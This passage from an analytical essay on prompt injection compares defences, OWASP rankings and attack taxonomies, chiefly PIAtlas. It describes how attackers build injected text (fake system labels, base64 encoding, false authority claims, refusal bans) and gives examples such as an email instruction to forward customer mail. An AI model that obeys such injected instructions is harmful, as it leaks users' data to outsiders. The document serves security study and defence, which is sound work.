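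The same rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak, since Copilot would have lost access to internal documents as soon as it read the outsider's email. But the rule would also have made Copilot much less useful, because Copilot's value comes from combining email with a company's other material.

More elaborate designs try to keep more of that usefulness. David C cites the paper on CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing harm through design. Some of the same researchers then set out architectures for different situations in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Damianakis and Psounis describe both approaches as constraining an agent's control flow (the sequence of actions it takes) and data flow (where each piece of information may go), whatever the model does.

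In the shop, a control-flow rule might set the assistant's steps before it opens an email: read the message, look up the sender's order, and draft a reply. An injected instruction to forward the inbox would then have no effect, because forwarding is not one of the steps. A data-flow rule might prevent one customer's details from appearing in a message to another. Both rules would hold even if the model treated the injected text as a legitimate instruction.

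This partly answers the hope for SQL-style rules, because developers can get firm guarantees about certain actions, though not about everything the model writes. Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest designs cover only attacks on control and data flow and do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data. An injected email could still make the assistant draft a false answer about the refund policy, using only permitted steps and permitted data. The guarantees also make the assistant less flexible. A customer may have a good reason to ask the shop to forward an invoice to their accountant, but an assistant with a fixed list of steps could not do it unless someone had planned for the request.

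### Few recorded incidents, and advice to contain the damage

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the best-known ranking of these risks, a top ten for applications built on language models. The August 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, as earlier editions did. It is the first edition to use incident data. According to Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in...*, OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioners' judgement.

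The two measures rank prompt injection very differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so few clean examples reach a public database. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, also sees the low count as a sign that defences are working.

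That may be so, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims did not notice. Incidents may also be recorded under another name. EchoLeak used prompt injection to disclose information, and both official records describe it as an information-disclosure vulnerability. Someone classifying incidents by effect could easily count it as sensitive information disclosure, OWASP's second-ranked risk. The low count is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is rare, and no evidence that an assistant without good defences would be safe.

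Success rates can mislead in a similar way. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public attack competitions, LLMail-Inject and SaTML CTF, achieved their goal. Many of these entries were presumably experiments, and the figure is not an estimate for current commercial agents. Even a 2% success rate would leave the shop at risk, because its attacker can keep sending emails. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 35 attempts would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

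OWASP now advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get through and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. It moved excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or independence than an application needs, from sixth to third on its list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security must start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". Constantin reports that Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that carry only the user's permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, but none of these measures requires buying a particular product.

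The warning about the system prompt has lasted better than the rest of the 2024 advice. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, reports that developers should assume attackers can discover hidden instructions and should keep passwords and other secrets out of them. OWASP adds, as Rossi and colleagues did not, that hidden instructions should never be the only thing that stops an unauthorised action. It is sensible to tell the shop's assistant not to forward customers' mail to strangers, but the mail system should also refuse to send it.

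## How later taxonomies divide the same attacks, 2024 to 2026

Rossi and colleagues expected others to revise their scheme. By October 2026 dozens of alternatives existed, and they differed in which attacks they included and how they grouped them.

### Whether jailbreaks belong on the list

The 2024 paper counts jailbreaks as prompt injection and remarks that the two terms had become "somewhat synonymous", especially on internet forums. Five weeks after the preprint appeared, Willison (2024) objected to this usage in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. As quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted user input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Willison adds that "if there's no concatenation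 of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection", because this joining is why the attack was named after SQL injection.

By that standard, most of the paper's direct examples are mislabeled, because eleven of the thirteen are attempts to get forbidden content out of a chatbot. Only goal hijacking and prompt leaking clearly target a developer's instructions.

Sander Schulhoff, lead author on the earlier HackAPrompt taxonomy, had also considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection. Schulhoff (2024) gave up that view in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, dated four days after the preprint was announced. Schulhoff recounts on Learn Prompting that this came out of a discussion on X about an attack that Riley Goodside had written in invisible text. A user called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether the attack was prompt injection, and Willison replied by explaining how prompt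 injection differs from jailbreaking.

There is a reasonable case for classing jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Both attacks manipulate a model through the wording of its input, and a single heading keeps a taxonomy simple, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* concedes. OWASP's 2025 list put jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar Security says that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does the same. But Damianakis and Psounis report that the August 2026 release of ATLAS lists the two as separate techniques, so the catalogue is weak support for merging them.

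A better argument is that prompt injections use jailbreak techniques. BrowseSafe is a collection of injections against AI browser agents, and Damianakis and Psounis found that 51% of its attack templates (reusable texts with the specific request left blank) give the model a role, a special mode or a fictional setting. The DAN jailbreak prompts use the same techniques. A developer who ignored jailbreaks would be unprepared for these injections.

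The distinction still matters to anyone choosing a defence. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests will not stop an injected instruction to forward a customer's invoice, because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task. Pillar Security complains that some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean.

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both. The grandmother prompt, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak, because there are no developer instructions to override. Making a support chatbot recommend a competitor is only an injection. If a shop had told its chatbot to discuss nothing but shoes, the grandmother prompt would be both. This seems the most practical of the definitions, because it lets a developer check separately whether the model's training failed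 and whether the application's instructions failed.

### Sorting by technique, goal, route and stage

In their PIAtlas study, Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They found that most sort attacks by something other than how the attacker builds the text, or mix several principles, as Rossi et al. did.

HackAPrompt, published in 2023 after a global competition in attacking language models, is the closest to the direct branch of Rossi et al.'s scheme. Its 29 techniques include virtualization and payload splitting. It marks which techniques are kinds or parts of others, whereas Rossi et al. list their ten classes without such links. HackAPrompt also includes techniques that Rossi et al. lack, such as forbidding the model to refuse or attacking a second model that checks the first, but it has no class for persuasion.

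The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capability in its March 2025 report AI 100-2. The objectives are to disable a system, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. An attacker who can only send queries is limited to direct attacks, while one who controls a document or web page that the model reads can attempt indirect ones. If an attacker used the same encoding trick once to extract a system prompt and once to get a drug recipe, Rossi et al. would call both attacks obfuscation, but NIST would separate them by objective.

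MITRE ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim. It divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms, and treats disguising a prompt as a separate technique that an attacker can add to any of them.

OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection, as Damianakis and Psounis describe it, has three independent scales. The first is the delivery surface, which can be direct input, retrieved content, tool output, a tool connection or persistent memory. The second is how the attack spreads, from a single-shot attack to text that copies itself from agent to agent. The third is encoding, which runs from plain text through base64 and invisible characters to images. A developer can describe one attack on all three scales without picking a single class.

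The promptware kill chain, which Brodt and colleagues proposed in 2026, divides an attack into seven stages. The first is initial access, when the text reaches the model, and the second is privilege escalation, which includes jailbreaking. On this view, an injection and a jailbreak can be successive steps of one attack, which offers another way to resolve the dispute over terms. Later stages include persistence, when the attack survives beyond one session, and lateral movement, when it spreads to other systems. The 2024 scheme has no equivalent of either because it describes only how an attack begins.

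NIST and OWASP both treat training data poisoning separately from prompt injection, so neither would class virtual prompt injection as a prompt injection attack the way Rossi et al. did. NIST classifies poisoning by the attacker's control over training data, and OWASP's 2026 list has a separate entry for data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

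### PIAtlas and its map of the 2024 classes

Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the attacker builds the injected text, not by what it asks for or how it arrives. They started from a fixed request that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address. They then identified six other things in the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply, and made each one a class.

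In instruction manipulation, the attacker manipulates the command itself, for instance by cancelling earlier instructions or presenting the request as a step in the user's task. Structural spoofing disguises the source of the text by imitating a trusted format, with a fake system label, earlier assistant reply or tool result. Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect but still readable to the model. Social engineering gives the model a reason to comply, such as a deadline or a claim to be the boss. (Rossi et al. use the same phrase for tricking a person into pasting a prompt, but here the target is the model.) Scenario framing changes the role or world in which the model evaluates the request, and output coercion dictates the form of the answer, for example by banning refusals.

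The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. Labels apply to stretches of text, so one attack can have several labels. The median attack among the study's benchmark templates combined two classes and three techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis placed each of the ten 2024 classes in their scheme as follows.

| Class in Rossi et al. | Class in PIAtlas | Part that PIAtlas leaves out |
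|---|---|---|
| Double character | Scenario framing, sometimes with output coercion | None |
| Virtualization | Scenario framing | None |
| Obfuscation | Obfuscation | None |
| Payload splitting | Obfuscation | Spreading the pieces over several messages (delivery) |
| Adversarial suffix | Obfuscation | Computing the suffix (search method) |
| Instruction manipulation | Instruction manipulation | Revealing the system prompt (goal) |
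| Active injection | None | Delivery |
| Passive injection | None | Delivery |
| User-driven injection | None | Delivery |
| Virtual prompt injection | None | Tampering with training data (access to the model) |

Damianakis and Psounis reduce Rossi et al.'s six direct classes to three. Merging double character with virtualization is easy to accept because they differ little. Putting adversarial suffixes under obfuscation is more debatable, since a suffix leaves the harmful request in plain view in front of it. Damianakis and Psounis include suffixes because they classify a computed string by its surface form, and they count meaningless strings as obfuscation. This grouping also obscures the fact that computing a suffix takes a program, while anyone can type a misspelling.

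Instruction manipulation keeps its name but becomes much broader. In PIAtlas it also covers any plain command, so nearly every attack has the label.

Structural spoofing has no counterpart in the 2024 scheme. Only 8 of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail have a category for it, and neither NIST's nor OWASP's is among them. Rossi et al. cite a paper that contains evidence of it, in which Perez and Ribeiro found that delimiters made their hijacking attacks more successful. PIAtlas counts these delimiters as structural spoofing because they make the model treat what follows as a new section of the prompt. Rossi et al. classified the experiment by its goal, so their scheme does not record the use of delimiters. Social engineering appears in their scheme only as part of an example, in the user's grief for the grandmother.

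The 44 schemes contain 1,488 categories. Damianakis and Psounis matched 779 to at least one of their six classes, assigned the other 709 to matters they exclude, such as goals and delivery, and found none that required a seventh class. This is limited support for the six classes being complete, because they did the matching themselves and their rules count a text that fits no other class as instruction manipulation, so few categories could have required a seventh.

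They also ran a test that did not rely on matching categories by hand. They had a language model turn each benchmark template into a list of numbers, instructing it to represent the text's rhetorical strategy and not its topic, and then grouped similar templates automatically. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, against 0.36 without the instruction. Grouping templates by source benchmark scored 0.40. The automatic grouping therefore reflected something about how the templates were constructed, but it was still sensitive to each benchmark's house style. Two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs.

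### How common each construction is

To measure how often each class occurs, Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of them. Of these, 4,663 were templates from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise any emails its defences stopped.

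Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplies 2,000 of the benchmark templates by combining five wordings with 400 tool names. The middle column below excludes ASB, using the study's counts.

| PIAtlas class | All benchmark templates | Without ASB (approximate) | Email competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 32% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 9% | 68.7% |
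| Social engineering | 29.5% | 52% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 24% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 15% | 11.8% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence prefer constructions that benchmarks neglect. The gap between the competition and the benchmarks is large for structural spoofing and obfuscation, with or without ASB. Competitors probably used obfuscation more because the defences included classifiers that read the incoming email, which gave them reason to disguise their attacks. For social engineering, much of the gap comes from ASB, and for output coercion the difference reverses when ASB is left out.

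The figures describe what competitors tried, which may differ from what worked. Only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject achieved their goal. The figures also come from one competition about one kind of assistant, and the sample overrepresents emails that got the assistant to use its sending tool.

The labels seem reliable enough for comparisons this large. One of the two researchers labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers, and matched the model on every class in 87.3% of them. Correcting for the disagreements lowers the competition's share of obfuscation to 63.2% and of social engineering to 59.3%, which changes none of the main comparisons. Agreement on the finer techniques was much lower, with identical labels in only 56% of records. Nobody knows how closely a second human would have agreed with the first.

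Damianakis and Psounis exclude datasets of jailbreaks that have no developer's instructions to override, and those datasets probably contain most of the role-play. The low shares for scenario framing are therefore a poor guide to what people type into chatbots, and they are not evidence that Rossi et al. were wrong to find so much role-play in the forums of 2023.

Rossi et al. hoped for a standard set of tests, but the benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents cover only some of the attacks. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn each cover two to four of the six classes. None contains a scenario-framing template, so an agent could do well on all four without being tested against a role-play attack.

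### An encoded instruction in an email

Suppose a stranger emails the shop's assistant from the earlier example. The email contains base64 text that decodes to an instruction to forward recent customer messages to an outside address.

The 2024 scheme first divides attacks into direct and indirect. This attack is indirect because the instruction arrived by email, and it is an active injection because the attacker sent it. But it fits the definition of obfuscation just as well, which mentions base64 by name, and obfuscation is a class on the direct branch. Neither class records both how the instruction arrived and how it was disguised.

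With PIAtlas, the person labelling the email decodes the text first, because the other tests apply to the decoded instruction. The attack then gets two labels, obfuscation for the encoding and instruction manipulation for the command. If the decoded text also claimed to come from the shop's manager, it would get a third, social engineering. Separate fields record the route, in this case an indirect injection through an email assistant. PIAtlas has no field for the attacker's goal, which here is data theft. If the stranger typed the same text into the shop's chatbot, only the route fields would change.

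Keeping both the encoding and the route is useful because they call for different defences. The encoding is a reason to decode incoming text before a filter checks it, and the route is a reason to limit what the assistant can do while it reads a stranger's message.

OWASP's three scales can also record both an attack's route and its encoding. ATLAS can too, by combining indirect injection with prompt obfuscation. Route and encoding clash in Rossi et al.'s tree because it has only one place for each attack. Rossi et al. could have avoided this by letting the direct techniques apply to indirect attacks as well.

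Rossi et al.'s scheme does have the advantage of recording how a prompt reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks and found that the delivery was decisive in many of them. The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser used a plain command, and the clever part was hiding it behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas classes this attack as instruction manipulation, a label that 99% of benchmark templates share. "Passive injection" is much more informative, because a developer can infer from it that anyone who can post on a page the agent reads is a potential attacker. The user-driven class likewise draws attention to the risk that someone will trick a user into pasting a prompt, which no analysis of the pasted text alone would reveal.

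The 2024 list of routes, however, is now too short. It has no obvious place for instructions that arrive in a tool's output, or that an attacker plants in an assistant's memory to take effect in a later session. OWASP's five delivery surfaces cover both. A developer planning tests could pair these surfaces with the constructions from PIAtlas, which would give thirty combinations to start with.
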